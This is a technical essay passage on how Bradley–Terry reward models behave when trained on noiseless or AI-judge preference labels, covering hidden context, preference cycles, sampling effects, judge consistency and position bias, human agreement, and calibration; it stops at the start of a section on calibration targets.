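Suppose a judge always prefers the response with fewer invented quotations. The reward model can't tell an invented quotation from a genuine one, but it can see whether a response has headings. Responses with headings happen to contain fewer invented quotations, so they win 60% of their comparisons with responses that have none. Apart from the headings, the reward model finds the two kinds of response indistinguishable. The best it can do is to give every response with headings the same advantage, and the projection sets that advantage to

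$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

A person with a slight preference for headings would produce the same gap of 0.41, but this judge doesn't care about headings and is certain about every pair. The gap measures how well headings predict what the judge does care about, and so reflects how little information the reward model has. If headings went with genuine quotations in 90% of pairs, the gap would be 2.2 under the same rule. If the network learned to recognise invented quotations, it could reproduce every verdict, and the gaps would start to grow without limit. The gaps would never measure how serious a fault the judge considers an invented quotation to be.

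Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat this problem generally in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects the verdict but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". In their formalism, option $a$ beats option $b$ in context $z$ exactly when $u(a,z) > u(b,z)$, so the labeller is noiseless within a fixed context and all the apparent randomness comes from averaging over contexts. The context can be the annotator's identity, the criterion that applied to a comparison, or a fact the annotator knew. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists the rubric, which matters for AI judges because developers may show a judge a rubric or a model answer that the reward model never receives. Invented quotations are slightly different because the evidence is in the text but the network fails to extract it, though the arithmetic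 is the same.

Thurstone's fluctuating impressions also fit this definition, with the momentary fluctuation as the context, so hidden context doesn't always destroy information about utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the context's effect on each option is an independent draw from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank the options by their average utility, under a mild condition. They also prove that without such an assumption, no method that learns from comparisons alone can always recover even the order of the average utilities.

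Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The other 20% badly need the information. If each user consistently picks the answer that is better for them, the fitted reward for an answer that mentions the grant is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, lower than for one that doesn't. This gap doesn't depend on how much the grant is worth to the students who need it.

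They also tested a case where the hidden context is the labelling criterion. In a public data set of human preferences, annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then measured how often each model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt (one designed to get round a chatbot's safety training) above a safe one. The helpfulness model did so 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%. They also used a variant of the reward model that predicts a spread as well as an average for each score to estimate how much of the variance came from hidden context. The estimate was 47% for the combined data, against 11% and 23% for the separate parts. A developer can therefore sometimes detect that labels mix several rules without a record of which rule produced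 each label.

### A rule that runs in circles

The reward model can also fail when its input includes everything the judge uses. For example, a judge might prefer a response that has at least two more correct points than the other, and otherwise prefer the shorter one. The judge compares each pair of these four responses once.

| Response | Correct points | Words | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 | B, D |
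| B | 3 | 80 | C, D |
| C | 1 | 40 | A |
| D | 0 | 20 | C |

The rule is easy to state and not obviously foolish, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no scores can put all six pairs in the right order. The verdicts also meet Ford's condition, so the best scores are finite.

We can find them from the win totals. A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each, so by symmetry A and B share a score, and C and D share a lower one. Call the gap $d$. The model gives A an even chance against B and a probability of $\sigma(d)$ against each of C and D, so

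$$\tfrac12 + 2\sigma(d) = 2, \qquad \sigma(d) = \tfrac34, \qquad d = \log 3 \approx 1.10.$$

The model therefore predicts 75% for A over D, B over C and B over D, and 50% for A over B and D over C, although the judge always makes these five choices. It also predicts 75% for A over C, but the judge always picks C.

The gap of 1.10 comes from how the wins are shared out, not from anything in the judge's rule. A and B each take half a win from their own match, which leaves each of them one and a half wins to take from the other two. The gap would be the same whether the judge valued a correct point at ten words or a thousand, as long as the six verdicts didn't change.

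This case is in one way more misleading than separable labels, where the score gaps keep growing and their size depends on the training settings. Here, any two teams that give each response a free score and train for long enough will both get 1.10, and their agreement would make the number look like a real measurement.

The gap does change when the developers add another response, E, which makes one correct point in 50 words. By the same rule, E beats A, which is longer and only one point ahead, and loses to B, C and D. The judge's verdicts on the original six pairs don't change, but B now has three wins, A, C and D have two each, and E has one. The new fit scores A, C and D equally, with B 0.91 above them and E 0.91 below. The gap between A and D has fallen from 1.10 to 0, although the judge still always prefers A. B was level with A and now scores 0.91 higher, even though it still always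 loses to A.

Individual responses can form a preference cycle only if each appears in more than one comparison. In a typical reward-model data set, most responses appear in only one, so the cycles occur between kinds of response instead. For example, short answers might beat medium ones, medium ones beat long ones, and long ones beat short ones. The network can't fit such a cycle unless it memorises individual responses.

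Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by counting. A labeller's win probabilities for $n$ responses are $n(n-1)/2$ separate numbers, but the Bradley–Terry model has only $n-1$ free scores. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and nine free scores. Modelling cycles in the preferences explicitly is one way to keep more of the information. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the preferences into a part that follows a consistent ranking and a cyclic part, and warns that fitting only the first part distorts the ranking when the second is present.

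### Win counts and the Borda count

In both examples the scores ranked the responses by number of wins, as they do whenever the judge compares every pair equally often. The predicted number of wins for response A is a sum of terms $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, each of which rises with $r_A$, so a response with a higher score has a higher predicted total. At the best fit the predicted totals equal the actual ones, so the response with more wins has the higher score.

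In voting theory, the Copeland rule ranks candidates by the number of opponents they beat. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the standard fit follows this rule when each pair has exactly one label, and uses the result to explain why RLHF works better than social choice theory would suggest. With one label per pair, a response that beats every other gets the highest score, and if the verdicts form a strict order, the scores follow it. If the verdicts form a three-way cycle, all three responses get equal scores.

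When the outcomes of comparisons are probabilistic, a response's number of wins is replaced by its Borda count, which is its average probability of beating the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count when developers draw pairs uniformly at random. For a fixed rule with no hidden context, every probability is 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rankings are the same.

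The fitted scores can rank responses differently from a majority vote when a hidden feature determines which of two rules the judge applies. Suppose a judge uses one rubric for 60% of comparisons, which ranks A over B over C, and another for the remaining 40%, which ranks B over C over A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so a majority vote would put it first. But B beats C every time and A 40% of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.4, against 1.2 for A. The fit therefore puts B about 0.3 above A and predicts that A will beat B only 42% of the time.

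Xiao and colleagues propose to prevent this by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, so that every label is certain. The fit then follows the Copeland rule again and ranks A first. The drawback is that a 60% majority and a unanimous one produce the same label.

### Which pairs the developers compare

Repeating a comparison can change the order of the scores as well as the distances between them, even though a noiseless judge gives the same answer each time. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With one comparison per pair, all three scores are equal. If the data set contains ten copies of the comparison between A and B and one of each of the others, the best fit puts A 2.5 above B, with C halfway between. The model then predicts that A beats C 77% of the time, although the judge always picks C. Repeating B against C instead would put B at the top and C at the bottom,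 so developers could change the ranking just by choosing which comparison to repeat.

Uneven comparison counts can have the same effect without a cycle if the model can't represent the judge's order. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the policy itself to the comparisons. The scores are the policy's log-probabilities relative to those of the starting policy. The true rewards of three responses are 2, 3 and 1, but the policy has one adjustable parameter and can only produce scores of approximately the form $\alpha, -\alpha, 0$. If comparisons of the first response with the third dominate the data, the fit makes $\alpha$ positive, which ranks that pair correctly but puts the first response above the second, reversing their true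 order. The trained policy then has a lower average reward than the starting policy.

Their labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but deterministic labels behave in the same way. If the judge always picks the response with the higher reward and each pair appears once, the best $\alpha$ is −0.76, which ranks the second response first. If the comparison between the first and third responses appears ten times instead, the best $\alpha$ is 1.08, which ranks the first response first.

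In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note that for certain objectives the best fit doesn't depend on how developers sample pairs if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they call this invariance fragile. Most of their results concern identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO in which a response's score, apart from a term for the starting policy, is proportional to its average win rate against the sampled opponents. They construct preferences with a clear best response and show that the choice of opponents can move that response to any rank except last. They also prove that IPO ranks responses correctly under any sampling if the preferences are strongly transitive. A noiseless judge with a strict order meets that condition, so sampling can change the gaps between its responses' IPO scores but not their order. This guarantee doesn't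 cover a judge whose verdicts form cycles.

### Separating the two causes

A finite gap doesn't show whether a hidden feature or a cycle produced it. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the two exactly. They treat the reward model as an embedding $\varphi$, which turns each response into a list of numbers, followed by a function that turns the list into a score. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Let $q$ be the labeller's win probability for a pair and let $\tilde q$ be the average of $q$ over all pairs that look the same under $\varphi$. Then

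$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D\big(q\,\|\,\tilde q\big)}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D\big(\tilde q\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta)\big)}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where the excess is measured from the loss of a predictor that knows $q$ perfectly. The embedding loss is the price of failing to distinguish responses. The agreement cost is the price of squeezing the remaining preferences into a single score. For a noiseless judge the perfect predictor has a loss of zero, so these two terms account for the whole loss.

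The earlier examples are pure cases:

| Example | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings and invented quotations | 0.67 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Four responses with cycles | 0 | 0.61 | 1.10 |

In the headings example, a score gap of 0.41 reproduces the 60% win rate exactly, so the only problem is what the model can't detect. In the four-response example, the model can distinguish every response but still can't fit the labels. The total losses are similar, and neither is far below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every pair even odds. A developer therefore couldn't use the training loss to tell the two causes apart. A better network or more input can reduce the loss in the headings example, but the four-response example requires something other than a single score per response.

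A better network may also just move the loss from one term to the other. Dong and colleagues describe three responses, represented by two binary features, that form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. If the embedding keeps only the first feature, it merges two of the responses, and averaging over them hides the cycle. If it keeps both features, the embedding loss is zero but the cycle becomes visible. The best fit gives all three responses equal scores in both cases, so the total loss is the same.

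Dong and colleagues conclude that richer embeddings involve a tradeoff. In their experiments on synthetic preferences and on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, adding dimensions lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. However, a richer embedding that keeps every distinction the coarser one made can reproduce every score the coarser one allowed, so the best achievable loss can't rise. An increase in the total must then come from limits on the scores or from how the experiment fitted them.

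Their lower bound on the cost of cycles also doesn't help with a fixed rule, because it weights each cycle by a factor of the form $\tilde q(1-\tilde q)$, which is zero when the verdicts are certain. The bound is therefore zero for the four-response example, where the exact formula gives the actual cost of 0.61.

### A truthful judge and a robot push

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the projection can pull an initially accurate language model that predicts the results of a robot's actions. In a simulation, a robot arm pushes a small cube towards a goal, past an object it should not touch. Each push ends in one of 12 outcomes, defined by where the cube stops, whether it touches the object and whether it drops. Nine of these outcomes count as hazards. The outcome depends on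 friction, delay and a small position error, none of which is given to the model. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these factors for each layout and push, so they had the exact probability of every outcome.

The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, was first trained on these probabilities. On unseen layouts, its estimate of the chance of a hazard was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Its training then continued with comparisons. For each comparison, the simulation produced an outcome, and a judge picked whichever of two candidate descriptions was closer to it by a fixed measure of distance. The judge always applied this rule correctly. But the model was not given the outcome, which was therefore a hidden feature, and the verdict on the same two candidates could differ from one comparison to the next.

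The Bradley–Terry loss used the logarithm of the model's probability for each outcome as that outcome's score. As a control, the researchers trained the same starting model on the same comparisons with a likelihood that includes the judge's rule. This likelihood sums the probabilities of all outcomes that would have produced the observed verdict. The results below use 64 comparisons per condition (a layout with a push) and two runs of each method. A false rejection means that the model rejects a push that the true probabilities would allow.

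| | Probability on outcomes that never occur | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Before the comparisons | 0.8 points | 1.7% |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 39.0 and 43.1 points | 12.8% and 13.2% |
| Likelihood with the judge's rule | 0.5 and 0.6 points | 1.7% and 1.5% |

With 16 to 1,024 comparisons per condition, the Bradley–Terry loss moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produces. In one condition, the model estimated the chance of a hazard at 36.7%, when the true chance was 20%.

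A smaller example shows why. Suppose a cube always stops at the left or the right of a table, with equal probability. When "middle" is compared with "left", "left" is closer if the cube stops on the left, and "middle" is closer if it stops on the right. So "middle" wins half the time, and the same is true against "right". "Left" and "right" also split their comparisons evenly. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives all three outcomes a probability of one third, even though the cube never stops in the middle. A likelihood that uses the rule gives the correct probabilities. "Middle" beats "left" only if the cube stopped in the middle or on the right, so those two probabilities must add up to one half. By the same reasoning, the probabilities of the middle and the left must also add up to one half. Since all three add up to one, the probability of the middle is zero.

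Shi and colleagues calculated the optimum of the Bradley–Terry loss before training. It put 37.9 points on outcomes that don't occur, close to the trained models' result, and predicted which of those outcomes would gain. More comparisons therefore bring the model closer to this wrong optimum. The researchers drew most candidates from the model's own initial predictions, and this uneven sampling made even the order of the optimal probabilities differ from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. The shift toward outcomes that don't occur persisted under four other ways of drawing candidates, on unseen conditions, and with 252 combinations instead of 80. Using 252 combinations did reduce the shift by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance.

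The loss of utility depended on the threshold for acceptable risk and on which outcomes were included. Four of the 12 outcomes are physically impossible, such as a cube that has dropped off the table but lies on it. All four count as hazards, so giving them probability makes safe pushes look dangerous. With the threshold fixed before the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model earned 3.2 points less utility per decision than the control. Resetting the threshold removed the loss, but that requires the true probabilities that the comparisons were supposed to replace. When the researchers left out the impossible outcomes, the Bradley–Terry model still put about 29 points more probability than the control on outcomes that don't occur, but the average loss of utility fell below one point.

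The experiment covers one simulated task, one small language model and one judge, and most settings have only two runs. The optimum depends only on the true probabilities, the judge and the choice of candidates, so it would be the same for a larger model, but the researchers didn't test whether a larger model would reach it. The control isn't ready to use as a remedy, because it needs the judge's rule in a form that a program can evaluate. The researchers could write that rule down for distances between 12 outcomes, but they didn't test a version that has to estimate it.

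## How close AI judges come to a fixed rule

The judge in the robot simulation was a distance formula, so it always gave the same verdict on a given outcome. An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of responses, and how often it does depends on the model, the pair and a few settings that developers choose.

### From prompt to verdict

An AI judge's prompt contains instructions, the user's question and the two responses. Developers normally keep the wording fixed, so it adds no randomness, but a different wording can amount to a different rule. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on ten pairs of responses, using two prompts that meant the same thing. Each model judged each pair 20 times per prompt. The response that won most often changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and pair.

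One response has to come before the other in the prompt. Developers can keep the order fixed, randomize it, or ask the judge twice, swapping the order the second time.

Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The software usually draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs may turn up different faults. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that models that always reason first can't produce valid output without this random sampling.

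The last step is the verdict itself. Suppose the judge answers with a single token, "A" or "B", and gives these tokens the scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, called logits. The temperature $T$ is a setting that controls how random the draw is, and the probability of drawing "A" is

$$P(A) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{T}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the temperature as the noise scale, so lowering the temperature makes reversals rarer:

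| Temperature | A wins, if the model gives A 55% | A wins, if the model gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 88% | all but 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | always | always |

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls a single verdict a "one-bit degradation" of these probabilities.

Reasoning moves the randomness to an earlier step. If $c$ stands for the text the judge writes first, then

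$$P(A) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(A \mid c),$$

and the last factor tends to be close to 0 or 1. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found this in three models that rated emotions in videos. Switching on reasoning pushed the probability of the chosen rating almost to 1. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives the likely reason, which is that the model has already committed itself in its reasoning and the verdict token only copies that decision. To learn how close the decision was, developers have to repeat the whole query and count the verdicts.

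Even greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable. Servers process queries in batches, which can change how the computer groups numbers when adding them. Because it rounds after each addition, a different grouping can shift a logit slightly. The shift matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, but one changed word can alter the rest of a long piece of reasoning. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested one trained model twice on 500 mathematics problems and got scores of 74.85 and 73.90, a difference they attribute to batching. They sampled answers at temperature 0.6, so rounding could change a word at many points.

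### What repeats, swaps and other judges could reveal

Researchers use "noise" for changes in a judge's verdict between repeated runs, for reversals when the two responses swap places, and for disagreement between judges or prompts. Each could indicate how strong a preference is, but under different assumptions.

How often a judge's choice changes across repeated runs at a known temperature shows the difference between the two logits. This difference measures preference strength only if it grows with how much better one response is. It may instead reflect how sure the judge is about which response is better. A judge told to prefer short answers could be almost certain that "Canberra" beats "Canberra, which is a city in Australia", even though it is hardly better.

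A deterministic judge can reverse its verdict when two responses are swapped. Suppose the judge's utility for A exceeds its utility for B by $d$, and the judge adds a bonus $b > 0$ to whichever response comes first. It picks A when $d + b > 0$ if A comes first, and when $d - b > 0$ if A comes second. The winner therefore changes exactly when $|d| < b$, so the two verdicts together show whether the utility gap is larger or smaller than $b$. The position bonus acts like the offsets deliberately added in one-bit measurement.

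This use of swaps assumes the bonus is the same for every pair. *BayesJudge* (2026) builds such an assumption into a statistical model, with a preference strength for each comparison and a position bias for each judge. If developers show each pair only once, in random order, the order becomes a hidden feature. Labels for pairs with a gap below $b$ then look like coin tosses, and labels for all other pairs look certain.

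Disagreement between AI judges is like disagreement between annotators who each always give the same answer to the same comparison. If the judges' biases are independent and have a known spread, the share of judges that pick A shows how large the gap between A and B is. Models trained on similar data probably share some biases, so they may all pick the same answer even when the difference is tiny. The noise scale also depends on which judges the developers choose, because a more varied pool has a larger one.

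### Repeated runs

In Yagubyan's main experiment, the same two judges compared each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The medians were only 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 pairs and GPT-4.1-mini on 10, but the rates for their least consistent pairs were 46% and 56%. (Rates can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.) Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on a typical data set.

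At temperature zero the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to numerical effects in serving, but the order of the responses also varied at random between trials. A deterministic judge that always picked the first response would appear to change its verdict half the time, and one pair did reach 50% at temperature zero. The rates are best read as upper limits on true run-to-run variation.

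Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models each judge 761 comparisons three times. The comparisons came from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chatbot conversations. With ties allowed, the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

They also tested judging without sampling on a task where the judge decides whether a summary is faithful to its source. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between sampled runs. They describe this as a trade-off between consistency and performance, but on this task developers could have had fixed verdicts with almost no loss of accuracy. A majority vote over three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

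### Swapped positions

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Every judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, and in the hard set one model wrote all six. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge's two verdicts differed, counting a win in one order and a tie in the other as a difference.

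| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| People, with a different person for each order | 15% | 33% |

The judges ran at their default temperatures, so the figures include some sampling variation. Some mismatches also arise because a judge's criteria shift between pairs. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and reuse it for every pair, mismatches fell by 16%. Stronger models were generally more consistent, and these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones may do better.

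The way researchers extract a judge's verdict can inflate the measured reversal rate. Some read the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token to avoid generating text. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that three Qwen3 judges didn't begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On these 924 pairs, the first-token method gave reversals 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished its answer.

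In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six judges on two collections of 200 texts, one of school reading passages and one of student essays. In ten of the twelve combinations of judge and collection, at least 86% of reversals favoured the same position, as a fixed bonus for that position would produce. Reversals caused by random variation would favour the two positions about equally often.

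But the bonus varies with the kind of text. When GPT-5.4-mini reversed itself, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the reading passages and only 3% of the time on the essays. Two Ministral models showed the same switch. A position bias measured on one kind of text therefore can't be used as a unit of measurement for another, and a data set that mixes tasks probably mixes bonuses of different sizes and signs.

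Averaging over the two answer orders removes much of the position effect and leaves the rest of the judge's rule unchanged. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this for 50 open models on eight benchmarks, and average agreement with human labels rose from 57.7% to 62.5%. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better, agreement fell from 48.3% to 45.6% because position effects had partly masked a preference for longer answers.

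### Cycles

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four judges to compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples of summaries formed a cycle. Random choices would give 25%. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a low rate affects many documents. Between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. In the worst case, 17 of a document's 56 triples were cycles.

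Cycles that no single score can reproduce may be rarer than these figures suggest. Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie if swapping the order reversed the verdict, and found no strict cycles for any judge on either collection. The usual failure was that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Such triples made up 3.6% to 29.3% of the total.

A position bonus predicts this pattern. If three texts have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and the bonus is 1, swapping the order reverses the verdict on each neighbouring pair but not on the outer pair. These triples therefore fit a judge that gives each text one consistent utility, and they show that the outer gap is larger than the other two. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had already linked failures of transitivity to comparisons between models of similar quality.

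In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that cycles and run-to-run variation are separate matters, since a judge could repeat the same cycles on every run. They had three small open models rank households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department. The Llama model produced the fewest cycles on all four data sets, while the Qwen model's rankings changed least between runs.

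Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as they added cases, whereas in their Bradley–Terry simulation it fell towards zero. This isn't good evidence that the judges' errors differ from Bradley–Terry noise. They drew the smaller sets of cases at random from the larger ones, so the expected share of cycles is the same at every size, whatever produced the verdicts. In the simulation, they instead spread the cases over a wider range of utilities as they added more.

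### How concentrated the probabilities are

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, asked models which party was more right-wing in each of 347,801 pairs of European political parties. GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive commercial model, gave a probability below 1% or above 99% for 74% of the pairs. On those pairs, its less likely verdict would appear less than 1% of the time even at temperature 1. The open model Qwen3.8-27B gave probabilities that extreme for only 16% of the pairs, and JEV, a commercial model designed to return probabilities, did so for 18%.

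Developers can't always use token probabilities to check how close an AI judge comes to a fixed rule. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI returns at most the five most probable tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and no probabilities when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic doesn't report token probabilities.

### Comparison with people

Published figures for human agreement on MT-Bench alone range from 63% to 83%, but they are based on different definitions of agreement. Feng and colleagues cite 63%, with ties counted as a third possible verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram give 64.6%. Yagubyan cites 81%, with ties left out. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculate 82.7% by comparing annotators with the majority vote, but they get only 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Feng and colleagues also cite 66% on AlpacaFarm, and Yagubyan cites 66% on Chatbot Arena.

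Agreement between different people doesn't show how consistent each of them is. Let $p_h$ be the probability that annotator $h$ picks A on a given pair, and let $\bar p$ be its average over the population. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_h^2 + (1-p_h)^2\big]}_{\text{same person, asked twice}} - \underbrace{\big[\bar p^{\,2} + (1-\bar p)^2\big]}_{\text{two different people}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_h).$$

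The variance on the right measures how much people's opinions differ. If 77% of all verdicts on a pair favour A, two people agree 65% of the time. This could happen because everyone picks A 77% of the time, so that one person asked twice also gives the same answer 65% of the time. It could also happen because 77% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, so that each person always agrees with themselves.

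To separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person, researchers must ask the same people again, and Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks for generated text lack these repeated judgments. Psychological research suggests that both occur. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) reviews studies in which individuals applied their own criteria inconsistently, especially when they had many cues to weigh, and in which even experienced people weighed the cues differently from one another.

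Labels from a single AI judge can reflect its own inconsistency but not differences of opinion between judges, so comparing them directly with labels from several people is misleading. Feng and colleagues conclude from the 33% for people in their table that human judgment is fragile too, but they gave the two orders to different people, so the figure includes differences of opinion. The 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro compares one model with itself. The closest equivalent to the human figure would compare two models, and Yagubyan's two agreed on the majority winner for only 22 of 29 pairs.

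*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates how much error remains after fitting a preference function to each kind of evaluator. The estimates are 0.321 for GPT-4o, 1.139 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.251 for a group of people. GPT-4o was much more predictable than the group, as one would expect of a single judge. Llama was nearly as unpredictable as the group, even though its error could not come from disagreement between judges.

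### Whether judges waver where people are divided

A judge's inconsistency could stand in for human noise only if the two varied together across pairs. Brocai and Becker tested this by sorting pairs by the difference between the two texts' human ratings. The table shows how often the judge's verdict changed when the texts swapped places, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and the quarter with the largest.

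| Judge | Passages, close | Passages, far apart | Essays, close | Essays, far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 38% | 16% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% | 8% | 35% | 6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% | 22% | 5% |

Every judge reversed itself more often on the close pairs. Feng and colleagues found the same tendency in their hard set, where a separate reward model gave the answers more similar scores and both people and judges were less consistent. Reversals therefore carry some information about how far apart two responses are.

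Reversal rates don't show how close a pair is on a scale common to all judges. Gemma-3-4B reversed itself more often on pairs that were far apart than any other judge did on close ones. Its reversals, like those of most other judges in the table, went almost entirely in one direction, so they come mainly from position bias. They are weak evidence of whether repeated runs in the same order would vary most on the pairs people disagree on.

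Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, come closer to testing that. They asked two small AI judges about 1,000 pairs of responses, 30 times each with written reasoning, and compared each response's share of the votes with a target share. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.35 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.43 for Qwen-2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Going from 10 to 30 votes barely reduced the error, so too few votes can't be its main cause.

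The judges' token probabilities did about as well as the votes. Dividing the logits by one fitted temperature per judge removed 28% of the mean squared error for Gemma and 34% for Qwen, so part of the mismatch came from a wrong noise scale. Most of the mismatch remained because the judges often favoured the other response or were unsure about different pairs.

The targets in this experiment came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each pair under randomly chosen personas, so the comparison isn't with real people. But *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites similar findings about people, with language models generally struggling to predict human disagreement across several tasks. Sampling an AI judge's verdicts at temperature 1 would give a Bradley–Terry fit some reversals, but the resulting gaps would reflect that judge's uncertainty, which can be high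 where people agree and low where they disagree.

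## What calibration means when the labeller is certain

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 99% chance of beating answer B. If the training labels came from an AI judge, this probability could be an excellent forecast of the judge's verdict but a poor one of what people would choose. Researchers usually test such probabilities by checking their calibration, and the result depends on whose choices they compare them with.

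### Calibration for pairs

A reward model is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives the first response a probability $p$ of winning, the first response wins a fraction $p$ of the time. Write $\hat p$ for the model's probability, and let $Y$ be 1 when the first response wins and 0 otherwise. Then calibration means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Researchers usually summarise departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by probability, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compute

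$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average predicted probability in bin $B_m$, and $\text{freq}(B_m)$ is the share of predictions in that bin where the first response won. An ECE of 0.10, or 10 points, means the predicted probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by 10 percentage points on average.

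Preference data sets usually list the winner first. If ECE were calculated in that order, the first response would win every time, and even a perfect forecast of 70% would look 30 points too low. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, therefore counts every pair in both orders. This gives a perfect ECE to a model that assigns every pair even odds, because the first response wins in exactly one of the two orders. A low ECE therefore means little unless the model also has good accuracy or a low log loss.

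Calibration measures whether the reward gaps have the right overall scale, but because it averages over pairs, it can miss a second kind of failure, in which the gaps are the wrong size on individual pairs. Suppose people split 55 to 45 on half the pairs and 95 to 5 on the rest, and a model gives the more popular answer a probability of 75% every time. The model is perfectly calibrated, even though it assigns the same probability to near ties and near consensus. Its log loss is 0.56, against 0.44 for a model that predicts each split correctly.

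### The judge, the public and the right answer

In the definition, $Y$ can record an AI judge's verdict, the vote of a person drawn from some population, or which answer is correct.

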